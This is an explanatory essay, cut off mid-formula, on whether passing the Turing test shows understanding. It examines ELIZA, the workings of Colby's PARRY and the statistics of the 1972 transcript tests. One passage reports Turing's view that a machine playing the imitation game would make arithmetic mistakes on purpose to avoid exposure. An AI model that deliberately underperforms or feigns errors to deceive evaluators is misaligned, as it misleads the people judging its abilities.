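# Does passing the Turing test show that a machine understands? PARRY's 1972 transcript tests and the arguments around them

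## Turing's test and what "understanding" might mean

In 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford University described PARRY, a program that answered a psychiatric interviewer's typed questions roughly as a paranoid patient might. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reported that psychiatrists and computer scientists who read two interviews, one with PARRY and one with a real patient, did about as well as chance at identifying which was which. If experts cannot tell a program's side of a conversation from a person's, does the program understand what people type to it?

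In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since then about whether passing it shows that a machine understands, mostly without PARRY in mind. They disagree partly about facts, such as what a given program can do, but much of the argument comes from people meaning different things by a "pass" and by "understanding".

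### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, questions them, and must then say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. If asked about his hair, the man might claim that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The players type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are, ideally using a teleprinter (a typewriter wired to another one in the next room).

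A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as before, so the standard is the error rate that an ordinary man achieves. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quotes at length a later variant with numbers, by the social psychologist Robert Abelson. In his example, judges comparing a man's typed work with a woman's can tell which is which 70 per cent of the time. A program then replaces the man without the judges being told. If they score 67 or 72 per cent, the program passes on this dimension. At 90 per cent its output is "too male", and at 55 per cent it is not male enough.

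A few pages after describing the man-woman game, Turing restated his question with a computer playing against a man, who took the woman's place. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, treated these as two games. In one, the judge answers the "woman-question" (which player is the woman?) and, on their reading, does not know that a computer is playing. In the other, the judge answers the "machine-question" (which player is the machine?). Only the machine-question matches what most people now mean by the Turing test.

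Scholars still dispute how much weight to put on the man-woman version. Some take Turing literally and think the computer must pretend to be a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sides with those who think he meant the computer to pass for a human being of either sex, because the rest of his paper and his other writings of the time support this reading. The choice between these readings affects how a test runs. Turing did not specify what the interrogator knows beforehand, and Colby and colleagues found that judges who know a program may be present start asking questions designed to catch one.

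Besides hiding voices, typing separates what Turing called the physical and the intellectual capacities of a person. A machine is not disadvantaged by lacking skin or a face, and the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

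Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (the Manchester machine of the day had about 165,000) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing alone gives 50 per cent, so the interrogator could still do better than chance, and the machine would need to escape detection only three times in ten.

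These figures come from Turing's prediction about the state of computing around the year 2000, though people often quote them as the test's pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone running a test can change the length of questioning and the success rate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing predicted in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed a test without such limits.

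### What a pass could establish

Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He declined to begin by defining "think", arguing that a definition drawn from ordinary usage would turn the question into something like an opinion poll. He did not define "understanding" either. He mentions it only briefly, when he answers an objection about consciousness by comparing the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate "really understands" something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He left readers to work out what a pass would show, and they have reached at least three different views.

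On the strongest view, understanding is defined as the ability to pass the test. This definition fails if anything understands but cannot pass, or passes but does not understand. Cases of the first kind are easy to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it played badly. He called this objection "very strong", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play well. His position is hard to reconcile with the view that the test defines understanding.

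A weaker claim is that passing the test is sufficient for understanding. On this view, anything that passes understands, but many things that understand may fail, so an honest machine that understands but fails is not a counterexample. A single case of something that passes without understanding would refute the claim. If the claim is about what is logically possible, that case can be imaginary, as long as its description is coherent. Some defenders therefore claim only that nothing without understanding would pass, given the laws of nature and the limits on what anyone could physically build. An imaginary machine too large for the universe is then not a counterexample.

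Weaker again is the view that a pass is evidence. It raises the confidence one may reasonably have that a system understands, and later discoveries can lower it again, for instance if someone finds a person typing the replies behind the scenes. (Philosophers call such evidence defeasible.) How far confidence should rise depends on how much likelier a system with understanding is to pass than a system without it:

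odds after the pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with understanding ÷ chance of a pass without it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of a system understanding are even before the test, and that systems with understanding pass nine times in ten. If systems without it pass three times in ten, a pass raises the odds of understanding to three to one, or 75 per cent. If they pass eight times in ten, because the judges are careless or the conversations short, a pass raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. On this view, passes in two different tests can deserve very different amounts of trust. Longer questioning, more skilled judges and more repetitions all make a lucky pass less likely.

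Turing's 1950 paper does not really settle which of these views he held. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes him to have meant a sufficient condition, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as proposing a probabilistic test, partly because he framed his forecast in percentages. The probabilistic reading, which treats a pass as evidence, is more useful for weighing an actual experiment, since no experiment covers every conversation.

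The distinction also eases a tension that *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) identifies in the philosophical literature. The conventional view is that passing the test cannot be a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet many people feel it would be just stubborn to deny intelligence to a machine that passed a full version. The two beliefs are consistent if the first is about sufficiency and the second is about evidence.

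### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" is no more settled than "pass". At least three senses run through the debate, and each is respectable in everyday use:

- Responding appropriately across many situations. A cook understands "fold in the egg whites" if she does it properly, objects when someone starts beating them, and knows what to try when the mixture collapses.
- Having inner processes of the right kind. Two pupils hand in the same correct sums, but one worked them out and the other copied from a crib sheet that happened to cover every question.
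- Grasping what words mean. A German speaker knows that *Regen* is about rain, whereas a tourist with a phrasebook may know only which reply to give on hearing it.

Testing for the first of these is much older than computers. In a 1637 passage that Colby and colleagues quote, Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but would never arrange its speech to reply appropriately to everything said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. He thought machines would also fall short in their actions, showing that they worked from the arrangement of their parts rather than from knowledge.

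If understanding means responding appropriately, a judge can observe it fairly directly in a typed conversation, although five minutes of talk leaves most situations untested. The judge can only infer inner processes and a grasp of meaning. With people that inference is nearly always sound, and teachers rely on it whenever they mark an exam. But extending it to machines requires a reason to think that they produce the right replies in something like the way people do, and a program from the 1960s had already given cause for doubt.

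### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the program in *ELIZA* (1966). He knew Colby and had acknowledged his advice when he wrote the list-processing tools he used to build ELIZA. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords and transforms the sentence by a rule attached to the keyword it finds (Weizenbaum 1966). The rules sit in a separate "script", and the famous script made ELIZA respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who tends to restate patients' remarks.

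One rule for the keyword "you" uses the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME). Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the pattern fits any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A companion rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), builds the reply by inserting the third piece into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means. Weizenbaum wrote that a similar rule, which turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", works "independently of the meaning of BLAH". When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark without content or, under certain conditions, returns to something said earlier.

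ELIZA's replies could read surprisingly like those of someone following a story. In Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come, and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". She adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that, except in the last line, any continuity in the dialogue is an illusion, because each reply responds only to the sentence just before it.

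Users credited the program with much more. Weizenbaum remarked in 1966 that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test" (Shrager, 2024, *ELIZA Reinterpreted*). He let students and colleagues chat with it in his office and saw many of them begin to grow emotionally attached to it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The best-known case is his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time. Weizenbaum recalled that she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room.

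These stories are weak evidence about the Turing test. Weizenbaum gave no counts. The secretary knew that she was typing to a machine, and her wish for privacy does not prove that she thought it understood her. Weizenbaum also told users to imagine a problem and talk as if to a psychiatrist, so they were not hostile interrogators. He noted that the replies quickly deteriorated when someone stepped out of that role.

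He had chosen the setting because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose and supplies the missing intelligence. ELIZA does show that a very simple program can easily give a friendly listener the impression of being understood. In terms of the formula above, a system without understanding has a high chance of passing an undemanding test.

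In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum argued that there is "no absolutely reliable test of understanding" even between people, because nobody shares another person's whole experience. He did not conclude that machines cannot understand. He wrote that understanding is always either good enough or not for a particular purpose, and that people feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and eventually solves the problem.

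He then showed a newer ELIZA script that did sums. A user told it that the radius of a ball is 10 and asked for the area. The program checked whether to treat a ball as a circle, and the user said no. It then checked whether to treat it as a sphere and printed 1256.6359. Weizenbaum claimed that, by his criteria, this program understood what people told it. Its range was tiny, with about a dozen keywords. It would have replied that it did not understand the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", which contains five of those keywords.

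## How PARRY produced its replies

Colby wanted a theory of paranoia that could be shown to be wrong, not a machine that understood English. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) wrote in *Artificial Paranoia* that most earlier accounts of the disorder were too vague for any observation to count against them. A program has to spell out every step, and psychiatrists can compare its side of an interview with a real patient's. Paranoia also suited the purpose because psychiatrists mostly agreed on who had it, with agreement of 80 to 95 per cent in several studies.

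The group invented a patient. He is a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone. He likes films and horse racing, and is touchy about his looks, family, religion, education and sex life. A few months ago he attacked a bookie who, he says, did not pay off a bet. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookies pay protection money to the underworld, so this one could have him injured or killed. He is eager to tell someone, but he drops hints first to find out whether the listener is safe.

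### The theory of paranoia

The group used "paranoid" to mean a way of thinking dominated by false beliefs that other people intend harm. *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode* (1973), a draft chapter, traces such beliefs to shame. Part of the mind judges that something about the person is wrong or defective, and then looks for someone to blame. It first rehearses blaming the self, but this sets off a signal of shame that warns of humiliation, so it rehearses blaming other people instead. That sets off no warning, so the person goes ahead and blames them. For example, a man who half-suspects that he is ugly ends up convinced that others are mocking him.

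The strategy works badly because accusing people makes them hostile, and their hostility exposes the person to more of the criticism he was trying to avoid.

According to the chapter, direct evidence for the steps about blame is hard to find. The chapter cites an experiment by Heilbrun and Norbert in which a recording of a mother criticising her son disrupted the work of patients with paranoid schizophrenia on a mental task. This result fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that these patients take criticism badly.

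The chapter states that the steps about shame and blame are "not embodied as procedures" in the version of the program it describes. That version starts at a later step, with a search for signs that the interviewer means harm. The 1971 program had no variable for shame either, so its success or failure in the 1972 tests could not show whether paranoia comes from warding off shame.

### The 1971 program

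An interviewer typed one sentence or question at a time, in ordinary English. The program searched each input for patterns of words and phrases, then classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. The malevolent class was wide. In Colby and Hilf's examples, "You are mentally ill" counted as humiliation, and so did a question about the patient's sex life. "You belong in a hospital" counted as an attempt to control him, and "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a physical threat. "I would like to help you" was benevolent.

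The searches ran in a fixed order:

1. a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill
2. the Mafia, or a related word such as "kill"
3. one of the topics he is sensitive about
4. a "flare", the group's name for a topic that leads towards the Mafia, such as betting or the police
5. a remark about how doctor and patient regard each other, such as "I don't believe you", or an apology or direct threat

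A match on any of these interrupted the current topic. If none matched, the program looked for an ordinary question it could answer from its stored facts about the patient.

PARRY used very little grammar. To recognise a question about work, it needed "you" or "your" and a word such as "work" or "occupation". It could therefore mistake "Where do your parents live?" for a question about the patient's own home. The programmers avoided this by listing "parents" ahead of "residence", so that the program checked for "parents" first. It couldn't tell where one clause ended and the next began, and it could easily misread long sentences. Three clinicians diagnosed brain damage in early versions. Colby and colleagues attributed these diagnoses to the irrelevant replies the program gave when it misread a question.

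Next the program adjusted three affect variables, which are numbers that stand for emotions: fear, anger and mistrust. Each ran from 0 to 20. A threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, by this rule:

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The "rise" is a fraction that depends on the remark. Suppose, with an invented figure, that an insult has a rise of 0.5. It takes anger from 0 to 10, but a second insult at that point adds only 5, because each one closes half of the remaining gap. Mistrust also went up whenever fear or anger did, by half the same fraction of its own gap, so the first insult would take it from 0 to 5. (The published formula for mistrust writes the emotion's name where it must mean the fraction, since multiplying by the level itself would send mistrust far past 20.)

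The emotions faded at different speeds. After each exchange the program subtracted 1 from anger, 0.3 from fear and 0.05 from mistrust. In the example, anger would be gone after ten quiet exchanges, while mistrust would take 80 to reach its minimum. That minimum would be 1 instead of 0 because every provocation also raised it, so an interviewer who had once upset the program could never regain all the trust he had lost. Colby and colleagues described the numbers as somewhat arbitrary, and they are best read as choices about how one character should behave, not as measurements of anyone's feelings.

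Mistrust also changed how the program classified what it read. It took an ambiguous word as a reference to the Mafia only if mistrust was above a threshold. A compliment normally lowered all three variables, but when mistrust was high it raised anger instead, as though the interviewer were trying to soothe the patient. The same sentence could therefore help or harm an interview, depending on what had come before.

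Finally, if none of the five searches had already determined the reply, the program chose one based on its levels of fear and anger, with fear taking priority. At high fear it evaded the question or asked why the interviewer wanted to know, and at extreme fear it ended the interview. At high anger, with fear lower, it ignored the remark and replied with an attack. When both were low, it tried to give a reasonable answer. The programmers had written nearly all the sentences beforehand, and the program selected among them. It could also insert the topic under discussion into a few suspicious questions.

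### When it recognised nothing

Like any program of this kind, PARRY received many sentences that matched none of its patterns. It then asked what the interviewer meant ("What do you mean?"), carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one. In one sample interview, it had just told the story of beating up the bookie, and the interviewer asked whether the bookie had got even. PARRY could not interpret the question, so it moved from "bookies" to "gangsters", the next topic on its route to the Mafia, and printed "No one has any power over gangsters". This reads like a gloomy and rather evasive answer.

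Choosing a paranoid patient made such accidents likely. *Artificial Paranoia* acknowledges that a paranoid listener reacts to a loaded word and ignores its context, which is of "obvious advantage" to a program that relies on keywords. Interviewers would also expect a patient with one obsession to keep returning to it. ELIZA's users forgave a psychiatrist for seeming to know nothing, and PARRY's interviewers similarly had reason to excuse a patient's changes of subject as symptoms.

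The group did not necessarily pick paranoia as a trick, since their theory predicted rigid and suspicious talk. The program produced such talk partly through its rules about fear and anger. But a reader who sees an odd reply cannot tell whether those rules produced it or the program failed to parse the question.

### Weak and strong versions

The interviewer could run the 1971 program in a weak or a strong version. In the weak version, the affect variables started as low as possible and rose slowly, and the patient tended to hint but had no worked-out delusion about the Mafia. In the strong version, the variables rose faster and the patient believed that the Mafia was after him.

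Two published interviews show the difference between the weak and strong versions. Their replies are identical until the interviewer asks, "Are you connected with the Mafia?" The weak version evades the question with "Racketeers do anything they want", while the strong version replies "You know, they know me". When asked how the Mafia knows him, the strong version says that they spy on him, and then that they want false evidence to frame him. The programmers had arranged the delusions so that some explained others, and they counted on interviewers to keep asking "how" and "why".

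### An insult, step by step

Suppose the interviewer types "You are mentally ill." The first search finds a match, and the program classes the remark as humiliation and raises anger. If anger is now high while fear and mistrust are moderate, the program prints a reply from its list of hostile counter-attacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" Anger then falls by one point per exchange. If the interviewer moves on to a harmless subject, the next few replies may still be hostile, which makes the program appear to remember the insult.

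The outcome changes if fear is already high. In an interview that the builders conducted, the interviewer suggested that the patient was paranoid about the Mafia. The program replied "You want to keep me in the hospital". When the interviewer said that the mentally ill belong in hospital, it replied "I know you are going to try to give me electric shock". The interviewer denied this, and the program typed "Bye" and ended the conversation. The denial probably made no difference, because the variables had passed the level at which the program ended any interview, although it looks as if the patient did not believe the interviewer.

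### PARRY meets ELIZA

On 18 September 1972, PARRY, running at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, conversed over a computer network with a version of ELIZA playing a psychotherapist. Cerf (1973) published the log in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* to entertain his colleagues. Shrager (2026) points out in *PARRY Parries Again* that this version of ELIZA was a descendant of a later rewrite by the programmer Bernie Cosell, not Weizenbaum's own program.

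PARRY opened with "People get on my nerves sometimes." ELIZA replied that it was not sure it understood fully, and PARRY answered, "You should pay more attention." ELIZA turned that into "Suppose you should pay more attention", and PARRY replied, "You're entitled to your own opinion." PARRY later told the whole story of the bookie, and ELIZA asked what else it would like to discuss. Near the end PARRY printed "You are a real nag." ELIZA asked, "Does it please you to believe I am a real nag?" PARRY then said goodbye, and ELIZA asked for $399.29.

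PARRY's half of the conversation is more coherent than ELIZA's. ELIZA mostly turned the last sentence around or gave a stock prompt, while PARRY had a story to steer towards and a simulated mood that carried over from one line to the next. PARRY's complaints about being asked the same things repeatedly are also fair, though the log doesn't show whether the program had detected the repetition or just used a stock complaint. Other replies are more clearly mechanical. PARRY printed "I went to the races" six times, once in answer to "Does that trouble you?"

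In April 2026 Lars Brinkhoff, who restores old operating systems, got a copy of PARRY from about 1974 running in an emulator. His colleague Rupert Lane then ran a conversation between it and Weizenbaum's original ELIZA, copying each line across by hand. This copy of PARRY has a "mild" setting between weak and strong.

### The 1974 program and after

Colby's group kept rewriting PARRY. Colby (1975) admitted in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that many replies in the early versions came from rules of the form "see x, say y", so "Hello" always got "Hi". By 1974, one part of the program recognised the input and a separate part decided how to respond.

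Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974), in *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia*, described the part of PARRY that made the decisions. It held about 50 "beliefs" about the interviewer, the interview and the patient. Each had a score from 0 to 10 for the amount of evidence in its favour, and about 150 if-then rules updated the scores during the conversation. The program also had 12 "intentions", such as getting help, telling the Mafia story or leaving, and at each turn it acted on the most important active one. It also handled short follow-up questions better. After printing that the patient was in the Palo Alto hospital, for example, it stored a list of likely questions so that it could interpret a bare "Where?" as "Where is the hospital?"

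Shame now took the place of mistrust among the affect variables, and with it the theory's central idea finally entered the program. Four beliefs could set it off: that the patient is dishonest, stupid, crazy or worthless. A question about how far he got in school, for instance, added evidence that he had failed there, and enough of that evidence led to the conclusion that he was stupid. When evidence for one of the four beliefs came in, shame rose. If shame crossed a threshold, the program went into what the group called the paranoid mode:

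- It put the humiliating belief back to its earlier value.
- It concluded instead that something was wrong with the interviewer, for example that he must be incompetent.
- It gave top priority to a strong response, such as an attack, a lie or a withdrawal.

Shame then fell, but no lower than half the highest level it had reached, so a smaller slight would set off the paranoid mode next time.

In a sample interview, this version interpreted a sentence very differently from its plain meaning. The doctor had been polite, and PARRY had just printed, "You have been helpful." The doctor typed, "I find you interesting." The program took this as a mild insult and inferred that the doctor was hostile. Because he had been helpful earlier, it concluded that he was neither honest nor friendly. These conclusions raised its anger, which activated an intention for dealing with strong feelings, and PARRY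 replied, "Are you trying to say something?"

A human patient might well react like that, since doctors call unusual cases "interesting". PARRY produced its reply without any knowledge of what doctors find interesting. Its recogniser had classed the sentence as a mild insult, and a rule linked that class directly to hostility. A later reply depended more on the conversation. After the doctor had called the patient "very sick", he typed "I really like you", and PARRY replied, "Never mind. I've got it all figured out." Faught and colleagues explain that the program rejected the compliment because of the earlier insult.

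Faught (1977), in *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model*, redesigned the model again around if-then rules and treated emotions as a way to anticipate what is about to happen. The program whose transcripts the judges read in 1972 had none of these later changes.

### What the program lacked

Both the 1971 and 1974 programs chose their replies from prepared lists. Colby called language generation one of PARRY's major shortcomings, and in 1975 his group was trying to tie the wording of replies more closely to the theory. Critics went further and argued that PARRY's performance came entirely from the canned sentences.

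PARRY kept track of its simulated mood and the topics covered during a conversation, but it learned nothing from one interview to the next and started each in the same state. The version described in the 1973 chapter also could not reinterpret earlier remarks. A suspicious person may decide in the evening that a friendly comment at lunch was a threat, and the chapter lists this kind of reinterpretation as a feature for a future model.

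PARRY's knowledge was also narrow. The 1971 program could answer questions about the patient's job, family, hospital stay and hobbies, and could say a lot about bookies and gangsters. It generally failed to recognise requests to do something, as opposed to requests for information. Colby wrote that a model of a paranoid patient has to be paranoid, a patient and a person, and that PARRY managed the first two reasonably well but failed at the third because its knowledge was too limited. PARRY would almost certainly have answered Turing's request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge with a stock evasion, but that might not have seemed odd coming from a paranoid patient.

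## What the transcript tests did and found

Before running any formal test, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) said they would call the simulation successful if psychiatrists using a diagnostic interview could not tell its paranoid behaviour from a person's. Over about a year, dozens of psychiatrists and clinical psychologists had already interviewed PARRY informally, and all but three judged it to be paranoid. In the formal tests, unlike these interviews, judges compared PARRY with real patients.

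### How paranoid did PARRY seem?

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) described the first experiment. Eight psychiatrists each held two typed interviews, one with PARRY and one with a paranoid patient from a locked ward at a nearby hospital. In half the runs, the psychiatrist interviewed PARRY first. A computer stored each message and printed it at the other end in a rapid, regular burst, which hid typing speed and hesitation. The researchers told the interviewers that they would be talking to hospital patients by teletype, and did not mention a simulation. Some interviewers still suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages.

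After every reply, the interviewer rated the paranoia of that reply and of the patient as a whole from 0 to 9, and explained both scores aloud to a tape recorder. In the recordings, experts made excuses for the program. One interviewer asked whether the patient had actively been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY printed "No one has any power over gangsters", a line it also used when it could not interpret a question. The interviewer called this a non sequitur, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Earlier in the same conversation, when PARRY responded to "How do you mean?" with "Shouldn't I be?", the interviewer commented, "This question didn't work too well."

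This interviewer's overall score jumped from 6 to 9 when PARRY first mentioned the underworld. It stayed at 9 until the end, although four of the later replies scored only 1 or 2 on their own. A single striking remark could therefore decide the final score.

Next the group mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists, chosen at random from the 1970 directory of the American Psychiatric Association, and 33 returned usable scores. Each received three interviews: one with PARRY, one by the same interviewer with a paranoid patient, and one with a patient who was not paranoid. The group did not tell these psychiatrists that a computer was involved either. Nearly all the scores for the nonparanoid patients were zero, so the psychiatrists did not see paranoia in just any typed interview.

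Of the 41 judges, counting both interviewers and readers, 15 scored PARRY as more paranoid at the end of the interviews, 20 scored the patient as more paranoid, and 6 gave both the same score. Among the 35 who didn't give a tie, 43 per cent scored PARRY as more paranoid, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 59 per cent. (If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure.) The interval includes 50 per cent, which Colby and colleagues took as support for calling PARRY a good simulation of a paranoid patient.

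The average conceals two opposite results, however. Three of the interviewers had met the strong version of PARRY and five had met the weak one, and the judges' final scores divide sharply between them:

| Version | PARRY more paranoid | Tie | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

By this measure the judges could tell both versions from the patients. If the judges had been guessing at random, a split as lopsided as 4 to 18 would occur less than once in 200 times, and one as lopsided as 11 to 2 about once in 44. The overall figure was near half because one version was too paranoid and the other was not paranoid enough. If the group had tested only the weak version, it would have had to report a clear difference.

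The group also compared the scores for individual replies. For each judge, it ranked all the replies from both interviews together by how paranoid the judge had found them, and added up the ranks of PARRY's replies to get R. With n replies from PARRY and m from the patient, it then calculated

Z = (R − n(n + m + 1)/2) ÷ √(nm(n + m + 1)/12)

Z is close to 0 if the two sets of scores are evenly mixed, and positive if PARRY's tend to be higher. The average over all judges was −0.02, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.51. Here too the strong version scored above the patients and the weak version below them, so the average is a poor measure of either.

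The difference between the two versions, which Colby and colleagues had intended, is probably the experiment's firmest result. They changed the settings that governed PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust, along with its stock of delusions, and psychiatrists who didn't know about the change saw more paranoia. The result holds even if the eight pairs of interviews are counted as the data instead of the 41 judges. Based on the published variances, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The result shows that the builders could control how paranoid the program appeared, but not that it matched patients.

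### The patients and the typing

The tests compared PARRY with very few patients. Colby and colleagues report that four patients took part, one of them four times. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, reports three patients, one of whom took part six times. The later count accounts for all eight interviews, but the earlier one does so only if a second patient also took part more than once. On either count, one man gave at least half of the interviews used to represent paranoid patients in general.

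A real patient could also seem artificial. Two of the published excerpts come from one patient, who believed that the Hell's Angels motorcycle gang meant to kill him. One interviewer felt that he was genuinely frightened. The other found one of his answers "somewhat like a put-on", because he had used the word "paranoia" about himself as if he had picked it up on the ward.

The head of the ward chose the patients and asked for their consent. Colby sat beside each patient and typed for those who could not. Several times a patient was unable or unwilling to continue, or the computer broke down, and the group excluded interviews that ended too early to yield enough replies. The results therefore cover only patients who could keep up a typed conversation for 30 to 40 minutes.

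PARRY also had help that the patients did not. Sylvia Weber, one of its builders, read each message before it reached the program and retyped any that contained spelling mistakes or characters the program could not accept. The group did not think this difference significant, and Weber never changed PARRY's replies. But programs that search for particular words are, as *Validation* acknowledges, very sensitive to the slightest spelling errors, and may miss a word like "hopsital" that a person can easily read. Her corrections spared PARRY some misunderstandings that would otherwise have appeared in the transcripts, which were also used in the later experiments.

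### Which one was the machine?

Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, then tested whether psychiatrists could tell PARRY from a patient. They sent each of 100 randomly chosen, board-certified psychiatrists a pair of interviews by the same psychiatrist, one with PARRY and one with a patient. This time they told the judges that one interview was with a computer model. Forty-one replied, and 21 of those (51 per cent) chose correctly.

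Psychiatrists may know patients well but not know what a program is likely to get wrong, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) were right.

The pair of transcripts printed in the report illustrates the task. PARRY's interview has only 14 short exchanges. PARRY gives its name as Harold Smith, complains that people stare, and talks about crooked gambling at a racetrack. Asked how it likes the hospital, it answers, "I don't communicate very much with others." These lines match an excerpt from the first experiment, so this is the weak version of PARRY.

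In the other interview, the patient says almost at once that the Hell's Angels have a contract out for his death. He asks what the psychiatrist would do in his position. He says he trusted a friend who turned out to be unreliable, and that he wants "a war with guns and knives".

Someone who already knows which interviewee is the patient can easily find clues. The patient follows up the psychiatrist's remarks and keeps to one connected story, while Harold Smith's answers are short and interchangeable. But a reader who doesn't know might well think a death threat from a motorcycle gang sounded more like a programmer's invention. The patient also asks "What do you mean by reassuring?", which is close to one of the stock questions PARRY used when it recognised nothing in the input.

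Popular accounts often merge this experiment with the earlier one. History of Information, for example, reproduces the claim that 33 psychiatrists read the transcripts and picked out the program 48 per cent of the time. The 33 psychiatrists took part in the first experiment, where they scored degrees of paranoia and did not know that a program was involved. The 48 per cent figure comes from the 67 computer scientists. Of the 41 psychiatrists who did try to pick out the program, 51 per cent were right.

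The mistake is easy to miss, partly because 16 right answers out of 33 would also round to 48 per cent. Colby and Hilf treated the two experiments separately. They cited the group's journal article, *Turing-like Indistinguishability Tests* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1972), for the finding that psychiatrists agreed about PARRY's paranoia, and presented the machine question as a further study, with judges who knew about the computer. All the judges in these formal tests were psychiatrists or computer scientists, not psychologists.

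### How much 108 guesses can show

For the psychiatrists, Colby and Hilf calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35.9 to 66.5 per cent. Anyone can reproduce it from the share of right answers, p, and the number of judges, n:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.512 ± 1.96 × √(0.512 × 0.488/41) = 0.512 ± 0.153

The interval includes 50 per cent, so the data are compatible with guessing, but also with psychiatrists being right nearly two times in three. The interval for the computer scientists, 36 to 60 per cent, is narrower because more of them replied.

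With only 41 psychiatrists as judges, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to identify PARRY. By the usual standard, a result counts as evidence against guessing only if guessing would produce a result at least that far from half less than 5 per cent of the time. With 41 judges, that takes at least 28 right answers. If psychiatrists could in fact identify PARRY 65 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of such experiments would fall short of 28. About 80 per cent would fall short if their true accuracy were 60 per cent, and about a third if it were 70 per cent.

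The evidence is stronger when the two groups are combined, with 53 right answers out of 108 and an interval of about 40 to 59 per cent. If the answers were independent of one another, this is fairly clear evidence against any large ability to spot the program, because an experiment of that size would miss a true accuracy of 65 per cent only about one time in eight. A modest ability remains possible, since the same experiment would miss a true accuracy of 60 per cent about half the time. Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and both groups' intervals lie below that figure.

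Colby and Hilf took "some comfort" in the failure to find a difference, especially because statistical tests tend to be biased towards finding one, a point for which they cited the psychologist Paul Meehl. Their argument applies to very large studies, because almost any two things differ slightly and with thousands of judges a test will detect even a trivial difference. A study with only 41 judges could miss a real difference. To show sameness, a researcher has to decide beforehand what size of difference would be too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything bigger. The group did not set such a limit.

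The judges' answers also violate the usual formula's assumption of independence, because all the judges read from a small set of conversations that eight interviewers had produced. A glaring blunder in one PARRY interview would make everyone who read it likely to answer correctly, and a patient who sounded mechanical would make everyone with that pair likely to answer wrongly. Asking another hundred people to read the same pairs would give a better estimate of how well people judge those pairs, but no information about how PARRY would do in a ninth conversation.

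A standard correction reduces the number of judges to an effective number:

effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

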